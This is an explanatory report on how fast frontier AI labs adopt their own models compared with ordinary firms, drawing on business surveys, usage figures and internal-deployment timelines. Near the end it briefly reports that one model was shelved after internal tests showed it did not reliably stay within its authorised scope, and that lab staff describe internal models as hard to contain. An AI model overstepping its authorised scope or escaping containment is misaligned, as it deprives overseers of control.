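# Why frontier AI labs may adopt their own models faster than ordinary firms

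## How slowly ordinary firms take up AI, and how adoption is measured

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They sell access to these models, and their own staff use them to write code, run experiments and analyse results. Several labs report far heavier use than their customers do, and OpenAI has compared its own staff with its customers. This raises the question of whether labs adopt AI sooner and more deeply than other companies, and if so, why.

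Most public evidence on AI at work comes from surveys of ordinary firms, such as restaurants, builders, law offices and banks. These surveys are a fair guide to how much AI is speeding up AI development only if labs adopt AI in the same way and at the same pace as other firms. If labs are a year or two ahead, research inside a few companies could be changing quickly while the national figures barely move.

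### Lag, breadth and depth

A new model usually raises a company's output only after several steps, and delays can arise at each one. Employees first need access, which means an account, permission and often a connection to the company's files. They then try the model, and some go on to use it regularly. Finally, the company changes its workflow, including who does which tasks and in what order. A company can move quickly through one step and stall at the next. For example, a bank might buy licences for all its staff in a month and find a year later that most of them use the tool to tidy up emails.

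The *adoption lag* is the time between a tool becoming available and an organisation using it to a stated degree. Between two organisations, it is the time from when the first reaches a given level of use to when the second does. The length of the lag therefore depends on the level of use chosen. In a made-up example, companies A and B can both buy the same coding agent (an AI system that reads files, writes and runs code and carries out multi-step tasks) from month 0.

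| Share of staff who use the agent every week | Company A gets there | Company B gets there | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | month 2 | month 14 | 12 months |
| 50% | month 6 | month 20 | 14 months |
| 80% | month 10 | month 26 | 16 months |

On a graph with months along the bottom and the share of staff using the agent up the side, B's curve lies to the right of A's. The lag at a level of use *u* is the horizontal distance between the curves, L(*u*) = t_B(*u*) − t_A(*u*), where t is the month in which a company first reaches that level. The vertical distance is the gap in use in a given month, and it can shrink while the lag grows. In month 10, A is at 80% and B, on a smooth curve through these points, is at about 9%, a gap of about 71 points. By month 26, nearly everyone at A uses the agent and the gap is only about 20 points, but B has just reached 80%, 16 months after A, its longest lag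 so far. The lag at a given level can't be measured until the slower company reaches it. An observer in month 15 knows only that B will trail A by at least five months at the 80% level.

The share of staff who use an AI tool each week measures the *breadth* of adoption. *Depth* is how much of their work they give to it. If 80% of staff at both companies use the agent, but A's users give it 50% of their work and B's users give it 5%, then AI handles 40% of the work at A and 4% at B. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar distinction between the number of users and the intensity of use. It reports that ChatGPT messages grew faster than weekly users between June 2024 and June 2025, but that evidence on intensity was thin.

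### Why new technologies pay off late

Economists' standard example of slow uptake is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, well after the first central power stations opened, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories. It took roughly another two decades for that share to reach half.

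Factories were slow to benefit from electric motors largely because of how their buildings were laid out. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Machines had to stand near the shafts, and factories were built several storeys high to keep the shafts short. Many owners who first bought electric motors used them to turn the same shafts, and gained little. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey plants, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But a working steam plant was too valuable to tear down, and engineers had to learn the new layouts first. Productivity growth in American manufacturing did not pick up strongly until the 1920s.

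In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson examined why measured productivity growth was weak while AI was improving quickly. They considered four explanations: hopes for AI were false, statistics missed the gains, a few winners gained at others' expense, or implementation takes time. They favoured the last. A new technology needs time to spread widely enough to show up in national totals, and it also requires *complementary investment*, meaning the training, new workflows and reorganisation that firms need to benefit from it. Firms must often invent these complements as well as buy them. Because the spending comes before the output, a firm can look less productive during the change than it did before.

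Kristina McElheran, who studies how firms adopt technology, similarly told MIT Sloan that a firm that innovates in one part of a system has to change the rest at the same pace, or the parts stop working together. She considers inertia and adjustment costs perhaps the biggest barriers to adopting AI, as they were for the internet and double-entry bookkeeping.

Access to AI and first use should come much sooner than they did for electric motors, because a chatbot needs no new building and anyone with a browser can open one. The comparison with electricity holds better for the redesign of work, which was the slow part of electrification. How long that redesign takes for AI will vary a good deal between companies, since some kinds of work are far easier to rearrange than others.

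### What the surveys of firms find

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey provides the best long-running series of AI adoption by businesses in the United States. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and contacts each one every twelve weeks. In September 2023 it began asking whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes at first and about 10% did by late 2025.

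In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to AI use "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%, though little of that increase reflected growth in AI use. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, compared the two versions by industry. Measured adoption was 47% higher in the new series for professional services and 159% higher for manufacturing, presumably because many manufacturers use AI in the office and not on the production line. There is also a gap between the two series, because a government shutdown halted collection from 1 October to 13 November 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*. A chart that joins them in one continuous line is therefore misleading.

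The share has climbed steadily since then. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's tabulation of the Census data, puts it at 17.3% for the two weeks to 16 November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, on the same question. The rise was faster than firms had expected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December to early May, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. The actual share passed 23% in late August.

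The latest figure is for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, when 25.0% of American employers said they used AI, three years after the Bureau began asking. There is another break in the series, because the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", as Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The wording changed after an executive order renamed the technology in federal documents. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first results after the change. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

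The same data show a lag of the kind defined above. In Willison's averages of six successive surveys, 40.7% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI by early October 2026, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. The large firms had already reached about 30% by February, so the smallest businesses reached 23.3% at least eight months after them. The lag is probably longer, but the data don't show when the large firms passed 23.3% because the survey question changed.

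Other surveys give much higher numbers for the same country in the same months.

| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025, in Allen | Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025, in Allen | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| The same survey | Workers who used it for work every day of the past week | 12% |
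| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025, in Allen | Share of the workforce at firms that use AI | 78% |

Allen attributes most of the difference to what each survey counts. Firms with 250 or more employees use AI the most, and they make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. A survey that gives every firm equal weight mostly reflects tiny businesses.

Weighting by employment closes only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analyses about 117,000 responses to a special Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26, finds that weighting raises the Census share from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. The rest of the gap must come from the wording of the questions and from who answers them. Allen suggests that Census respondents may take the question to mean substantial use, and that the senior executives who answer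 the Survey of Business Uncertainty may feel pressure to report using AI as a sign of efficiency. The Census supplement also had a response rate of only around 10%, so the firms that replied may differ from those that did not.

AI labs are best compared with large firms that work with information. Bonney and colleagues found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI. Comparing a lab with the national rate, a quarter of firms, would exaggerate the lab's lead.

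These figures all measure how many firms use AI, and use within firms looks much more limited. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms use AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, which is unsurprising given such light use. The European Central Bank found that 70% of euro-area firms use AI but very few use it intensively, according to PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users*. Small firms can show a similar pattern. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey in which 86% of firms used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully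 built it into their core operations. The respondents were alumni of the bank's own business programme, so the 86% can't be generalised to all small firms.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, asked 1,719 people in May and June about the later steps of adoption, where firms roll AI out widely and look for profit. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function, at a time when the Census share was about 21%. The respondents are not representative of businesses in general, because more than a third of those whose company size is known worked for companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. The survey is therefore more useful for tracking trends than for estimating how many firms use AI.

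At those large companies, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. A company counts towards the 40% even if it scales agents in only one function, so the figure overstates how far agents have spread within companies. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) put agent deployment in 2025 in single-digit percentages in nearly every business function.

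In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some contribution to operating profit, about the same as the year before, while 80% said AI had improved their own productivity. The theory of complementary investment predicts this pattern, since individuals gain first and companies gain after they reorganise. But the pattern could also arise because people overrate how much the tools help them, and an opinion survey cannot show which explanation is right.

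### What holds firms back

A lack of expertise is the most common reason European firms give for deciding against AI. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), gives Eurostat's 2025 figures for companies with ten or more staff that had considered AI. About 70% cited a lack of relevant expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% worries about breaching data protection. Only 18% said that AI was not useful to them, but this may understate how many firms hold that view, because a firm that thinks AI useless may never have considered it and so would not be counted.

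Euronews (2026) reports far lower shares, such as 8% for data protection, probably because its figures cover all firms, not only those that had considered using AI. The top barriers come in the same order among companies with more than 250 staff, with lack of expertise at 10% and incompatible systems at 6%.

The ECB found the same top obstacle among euro-area firms that use AI little or not at all, followed by data, privacy and ethical concerns, and then incompatibility with existing systems. Incompatibility is partly a problem of access to data. An assistant that cannot reach the customer database or the old accounting software can answer general questions but do little of the company's actual work. Connecting it triggers the security and legal review that many firms also name as an obstacle.

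Delays from purchasing are harder to see in the figures. A large company typically has to choose a supplier, check its security, agree on what happens to the company's data and find a budget before staff can log in. Epoch AI's poll gives indirect evidence of these delays. Among Americans who had used AI in the past week, 36% had used it for work, but only about 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot, and another 18% were not sure. Many people evidently start using AI for work before their employer has arranged access, though some of those employers may not want to pay for it.

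Firms that get past these early obstacles then face running costs, such as the charge for each token (the unit of text that a model reads or writes). A fifth of respondents to McKinsey's survey said these costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Respondents at the companies that profit most from AI were about three times as likely as others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents, which suggests that price mainly limits how deeply firms use AI.

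Redesigning work is probably the slowest step in adopting AI, and McKinsey's data are at least consistent with that. Tinkoff and colleagues classed 6% of respondents as "high performers" because they attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But the group had only 92 people, and all the answers are self-reported. Well-run, profitable companies may also find it easier to reorganise, in which case some of their gains from AI come from good management rather than the redesign.

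## Why labs may adopt faster: skilled staff, no purchasing process and cheap use

Some observers, including economists at OpenAI, think frontier labs escape most of these delays. The economists' paper, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), compares how three groups use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: people with personal accounts, people whose employers pay for their accounts, and OpenAI staff. Staff use it far more heavily than either group of customers. The economists attribute much of this difference to the company itself, which they call "an unusually favorable environment" for AI agents. Its workers know frontier models well, extra use costs little, and the organisation supports it. Training and informal sharing of know-how are common, and much of the work is close to the systems OpenAI is developing.

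Johnston and colleagues reason that if use depended only on how capable the models are, it would be similar wherever people can get the same model. Because use differs so much between the three groups, they conclude that it must also depend on the setting, including whether the agent can reach the right files, what managers expect, how skilled the staff are and whether anyone can check the results. The inference is fair, but it doesn't show which part of the setting matters most. The groups also differ in other ways, since people who choose to work at an AI company are probably keener on AI than most, and they sometimes get newer models than customers do.

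The evidence comes from an interested party. Most of the economists work for OpenAI, and Holtz and Tambe, who hold university posts, took part as paid contractors. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that OpenAI both sells Codex and measures its success.

### Skilled staff

European firms that decide against AI most often cite a lack of expertise, so a lab whose staff already know the models should save time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers the best evidence on how much expertise helps people who already use an agent. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

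An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked at how precisely users framed their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating applies to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never written code but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Other classifiers judged whether the user got what they wanted. A session counted as a *verified success* only if it also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

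| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success in sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |
| Claude's actions per prompt | about 5 | about 12 (experts) |
| Claude's output per prompt | about 600 words | about 3,200 words (experts) |

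Anthropic compared success rates between sessions that had the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and whose users had similar jobs. Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, which weakens the case for a large advantage at labs, because ordinary firms have many people with a working knowledge of their own field. A coding background also mattered little, with people in software occupations reaching verified success in about 30% of sessions and people in other occupations in about 26%. This evidence suggests that hospital billing staff could direct an agent on billing problems fairly well.

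Experts stand out more in how much work they hand over. An expert's prompt led to more than twice as many actions and about five times as much output as a novice's. AI researchers mostly direct agents within their own field, so they can probably give the agents larger tasks than a newcomer could.

The study has some weaknesses as evidence about labs. The ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript, so a session that goes smoothly may make its user look more expert. Everyone in the sample already used Claude Code, so the study can't show whether expertise gets people to start. It also measured knowledge of the task, whereas Johnston and colleagues have in mind familiarity with the models. Someone who follows the models closely knows which jobs they can do, and when a new version makes it worth retrying a job that failed three months earlier. That may well matter more for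 the speed of adoption than knowledge of the task.

### No purchasing process

A lab is its own supplier, so it skips most of the purchasing process that delays other large companies. It may save this time repeatedly, because coding tools change every few months and a cautious company may review each new one. Labs do have internal rules on models and data, which can also cause delays.

It is hard to say how many months labs save by having no purchasing process, but purchasing can explain only part of the difference. Organisational users in the Codex study already had accounts on a business or enterprise plan, yet only 17.3% of those who were active had used Codex in the previous four weeks, though some of their employers may have disabled or restricted it.

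Adoption also took time inside OpenAI, even though staff had skilled colleagues and free access. OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025, in a limited version that ran only from a command line. The Next Web reports that roughly 40% of employees used it in August 2025, and nearly 98% by June 2026. In January 2026, nine months after the release, the legal and recruiting departments were still doing almost none of their AI work in Codex.

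### Management support and training

The legal and recruiting departments then switched to Codex much faster than engineers had. Codex produced about 20% of their AI output tokens by early April 2026 and about 75% within another month. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex's share for the average lawyer or recruiter at the company was above 85% by June.

Johnston and colleagues note that the switch coincided with a company-wide effort to use Codex, with training sessions and regular feedback. In ordinary firms, similar efforts often stall because nobody has the job of teaching people or rearranging the work. Know-how can spread through *skills*, which are reusable instructions for a complex task. A lawyer who works out how to have Codex compare two versions of a contract can save the method as a skill for the rest of the team to use.

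The timing fits the idea that training speeds up adoption but does not prove it. Codex was also improving during those months, and the departments that switched late could learn from the engineers' experience. A company could test the effect by training some departments several months before others and comparing them, but OpenAI pushed the whole company at once.

Ordinary firms can also have managers who are as keen on AI use as any lab's. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* describes how Uber encouraged its staff to use as many tokens as they could and rewarded them for it. The company spent its entire annual AI budget in four months, and the cost forced it to cap what each user could spend.

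### Cheap use

Johnston and colleagues say that one more task costs a lab very little, and add in a footnote that OpenAI sets no limit on how much AI its staff may use. This removes the running costs that a fifth of respondents to McKinsey's survey named as a constraint. It also makes trial and error much cheaper. A team that reorganises its work around agents has to try many arrangements, and most will fail. An engineer at a lab can set five agents on the same problem and discard four of the results, while an engineer elsewhere may have to justify the expense.

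Companies outside the labs have started to ration AI use. According to ITPro, Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks because of soaring prices, and complained of "non-engineers" who used it to turn PDFs into slides. Cheap subscriptions don't avoid the problem for long. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Anthropic stopped some subscribers from running outside agent programs on flat-rate plans, because agents making thousands of requests a day used more computing power than the fee could cover. The $1.3 million bill belonged to OpenClaw's creator, an engineer named Steinberger, who had already joined OpenAI by the time of the report.

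OpenAI has published figures for what its researchers' use would cost at customer prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 6 September, gave the first figures, for mid-August. A second report with the same main title, released on 18 November, gave figures for October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives the levels for September. Willison (2026) read the July figure from OpenAI's chart.

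| Period in 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Researcher at the 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Into July | about $150–165 | |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

One researcher in ten uses more than the amount in the right-hand column, so a small group accounts for a large part of the total. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Its figures cover most, but not all, of their agent use.

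The median quadrupled in the two months after mid-August, equivalent to doubling every month. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a note for Epoch AI, found a similar pace by fitting separate growth rates before and after a break in the trend. The median rose more slowly in October, by 62%, while the 90th percentile more than doubled.

Low cost can't explain why use rose so steeply from late July. The June paper on Codex already mentioned unlimited use in a footnote, yet for weeks afterwards the median researcher still used only about $150 a day. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI released to customers in September. If so, the new model gave researchers a reason to take it up, and unlimited use let them do so at once. A higher price per token for the new model would also raise these figures,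 even if researchers did no more with it.

Running time avoids that problem because it does not depend on prices. OpenAI adds up the hours its researchers' agents run and divides by eight to get *agent-workdays*. Agents ran for fewer hours than the hours of human labour until June 2026, but by mid-August they ran 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. For a made-up team of 100 people working eight hours each, that would be 2,480 agent hours a day, or roughly one agent per person running around the clock. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), citing the November report, adds that running time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays a day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

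So the rise in use is real, and not only a rise in price. But these measures don't show how much the researchers gain from using AI. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that agent-workdays count how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce. Six hours spent on a wrong approach add as much to the total as six hours spent finding a serious bug. People with free and unlimited use also have little reason to avoid waste, so a lab's usage probably includes more low-value work than that of a firm that pays by the token.

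The October figure would be a very large expense for another company. At $2,400 a day over 250 working days, a median researcher's use comes to $600,000 a year, and a firm with 50 such users would have to budget $30 million. At the 90th percentile, one person's use costs $5.75 million a year. Large customers may get discounts, and one month's rate is a poor guide to a whole year when use is growing this fast. Still, $600,000 is several times what most software engineers earn, and few finance departments would approve it without evidence that it pays off.

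A lab also pays to run its models, but its cost is not the list price, and The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what it spends internally. If running the models cost a third of the list price, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same use would cost the lab $200,000 a year per researcher. Labs would then have a large cost advantage over every other user of their models.

### What the computing power could do instead

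One objection to this calculation is that it leaves out what the lab gives up. Agents run on the same kind of specialised chips that labs need to train models and serve customers, so the lab can't use a researcher's agent's computing time for an experiment or sell it. The value of the best alternative use is called the *opportunity cost*, and it can be much higher than the cost of running the chips.

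A lab's cost of using its own models depends mainly on whether it has spare computing power. If some chips would otherwise sit idle at night, extra use costs little more than the electricity. If every chip is busy and customers are waiting, $2,400 of use by a researcher may displace up to $2,400 of sales, and the lab pays about as much as an outside firm would. Most labs are probably closer to the second case, at least for now.

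OpenAI's September report calls computing power a "gating factor" for its research that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. The company's president, Greg Brockman, has also discussed the scarcity of computing power in interviews, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, notes that computing power for experiments makes up a substantial share of the cost of frontier AI research.

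There is also some direct evidence that OpenAI can usually find other uses for its chips. On 7 August the company restricted where its staff could run Astra, after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models in a set of reinforcement learning workloads (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) fell by 59.2%. The amount used by other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in those workloads, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

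When a lab's leaders allow unlimited use, they give up computing power that could go to other work. This still removes a delay, because researchers don't need approval for each new use and the leaders only have to decide once how to divide the chips. An outside firm has to find cash for each increase in use. A lab may also get more back from the same spending, since one improvement to a model can benefit all the products it sells. But if computing power gets scarcer, a lab could end up setting caps, as Uber did.

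OpenAI has asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power or headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents. In the November report, the median answer was 30% of computing power or, when OpenAI asked about staff instead, 40% of headcount. According to the Russian report, the survey covered 101 people in the research organisation, and the trade would have lasted three months.

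Based on those answers, a team of six with agents would do about as well as a team of ten without them. Each person with agents would then be worth about 1.7 people without them, if the work divides evenly, which research often does not. The answers also suggest that computing power is scarcer than staff, since the median researcher would give up a smaller share of computing power than of colleagues to keep the same tools. That supports the objection that staff use is costly to a lab.

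The survey is a better test than asking whether people find the tools useful, because researchers compete for computing power and colleagues and know how valuable both are. But the trade was hypothetical, so respondents gave up neither by overstating how much they valued the tools. The question also covered only three months, which is too short for a smaller team to feel all the effects. Researchers who have rebuilt their working day around agents may also overstate how badly they would manage without them.

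## Why labs may adopt faster: use of new models before release

Lab staff can also use a new model weeks or months before anyone outside can buy it. *Internal deployment* means the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, notes that the company's exclusive use can be temporary or can last for the model's whole life. If it is temporary, customers lag behind the lab partly because they can't adopt a model that is not yet on sale, however keen or well funded they are.

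### From training to release

Lab staff can use a model before it is finished, because engineers save working copies, called snapshots, during training. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training "for provisional internal use and evaluation", according to the model's system card (the developer's published report on its capabilities and safety tests), as quoted by Pistillo. More staff used the snapshots over time.

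Companies may test a model before staff get it, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether labs assessed internal models as thoroughly as public ones. Stix and colleagues suspected that staff might be using models with fewer safety constraints than customers had, but called this speculative. In 2026 the two labs with the best-documented cases added checks. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before staff could use it, which it had not done for earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before internal use. Staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent only after a further period of restricted use.

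While staff use the model, the company prepares it for customers by testing whether people can trick it into giving harmful help and by setting up monitoring for a much larger group of users. Staff use can contribute to this work, so part of the delay before release is a trial period with employees as the first users. For example, OpenAI based its monitoring of Astra's customers on the system it already ran internally.

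Customers may then get the same model, a restricted version of it, or nothing. Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of the model's powerful capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). Fable's safeguards block some requests that could help attackers as well as defenders, and Anthropic kept most of these blocks in Fable 5.1. If lab staff work without such blocks, they keep an advantage over customers after release, though it would be mainly in security work and perhaps small in ordinary programming.

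### How long customers wait

Few companies publish the date staff first used a model. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on what developers should disclose about internal models, and proposed that developers report how they use these models. The table marks each starting date as stated if it comes from the company and as inferred otherwise. For Anthropic's unreleased models, it uses the month training ended as the starting date.

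| Model | First known use by staff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Six months before release (stated) | March 2023 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Late in training, no date (stated) | February 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (stated) | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | 6 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | Before release, no date (stated) | 23 April 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 (stated), perhaps late July (inferred) | 3 September 2026, to businesses first | At least 27 days, perhaps 5–6 weeks |
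| GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September 2026 (inferred) | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | Open |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 (inferred) | None by 5 November 2026 | 3–4 months so far |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | August–September 2026 (inferred) | None by 5 November 2026 | 1–3 months so far |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September–October 2026 (inferred) | None by 5 November 2026 | Up to 2 months so far |

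Mythos Preview has the firmest dates, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the day staff received the first early version. But the six weeks understate how long most customers waited, because Anthropic released the model only to partners who would use it to defend software against attack. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, says in *Claude Mythos* that it was the first model since GPT-2 that its developer at first withheld from the public altogether. Ordinary customers got Fable 5 in June. If that was the first model on general sale to match Mythos Preview, they got comparable capability more than three months after Anthropic's staff did.

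The Astra dates are less certain. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where staff could run the model, so they must have had it by then. The late-July date is based on Willison's guess about why OpenAI's usage rose so steeply. The release was also gradual. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited it to businesses at first.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal safety tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In those tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. A company can test a model without letting staff use it for their work, so this case shows only that the model existed inside OpenAI by late September.

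The names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express (2026) gives the months in which their training runs ended. Staff may have used snapshots earlier, or had to wait for a review, so the true gaps could be somewhat longer or shorter. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and outsiders can't check how large a step each model was.

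METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, lists Google and Meta, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, as companies that gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Labs also held models back in earlier years. GPT-4's six-month gap is longer than any completed gap in the table, and METR also found an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company never released.

Even when the gap between internal use and release is short, customers may have the same newest model as staff only briefly. An unsigned blog post, *The OpenAI Trajectory*, dates the release of GPT-5.5 to 23 April 2026 and the start of internal testing of GPT-5.6 to 30 April. OpenAI has not confirmed the second date. If that date is right, customers had the company's newest working model for one week before some staff started testing the next one.

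### What a head start is worth

The value of early access depends on how quickly models are improving. A common measure of capability is the length of task that a model can complete on its own, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time of this length at roughly four months, compared with seven months under the earlier trend. If staff get a model *g* months before customers and the doubling time is *d* months, staff can hand over tasks 2^(*g*/*d*) times as long as customers can. For a three-month gap and a four-month doubling time, this is 2^(3/4), or about 1.7.

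| Gap | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times as long | 1.1 times as long |
| 3 months | 1.7 times as long | 1.3 times as long |
| 6 months | 2.8 times as long | 1.8 times as long |

Suppose the best model on sale can complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, which is Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6. With a three-month head start, lab staff could delegate tasks of about 20 hours. They might then be able to hand over a whole experiment instead of one part of it. The table also shows that GPT-4's six-month gap before release, at the old pace of progress, gave about as much of an advantage as three and a half months would at the new pace.

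This calculation assumes smooth progress, but models improve in jumps, so the value of a six-week gap depends on how much better the new model is. In METR's tests, Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which is at least a third longer than Opus 4.6 could. The formula predicts an increase of about a third over six weeks, but 16 hours was near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure, so the real increase may have been much larger.

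Measurement still lags behind capabilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), covers public models, which can't show how far ahead the internal ones are. Unreleased models seem to be ahead of the trend set by released ones. One indirect sign is that METR put Anthropic's recent rate of progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate once it counted unreleased models, compared with the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could miss the acceleration, apart from a single jump at Mythos.

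The formula may also overstate a lab's lead over firms that buy from several suppliers. A firm that can't use Astra yet may use Anthropic's best model instead, so early access to Astra gives OpenAI a lead only if Astra is better than every model on the market. When OpenAI released Astra, it claimed that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. If so, OpenAI's staff had already been using a better model than any customer could buy for some weeks, though perhaps only a slightly better one.

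### Models that labs may never release

All of this assumes that customers eventually get the same models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their newest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that these models are far more powerful than the public ones, and hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. The debates are about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

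If staff get models three months before the public, and the length of tasks models can handle doubles every four months, staff always have models that handle tasks 1.7 times as long. If labs instead kept new models for internal use only, customers would never get them, and the difference could grow. If internal and public models started equal and the public ones then stopped improving, internal models would handle tasks 8 times as long after a year (2^(12/4)). Perhaps more likely, labs would keep releasing models, but the public ones would improve at the old pace, doubling every seven months. The ratio would then be about 2.4 after a year, again starting from equal models.

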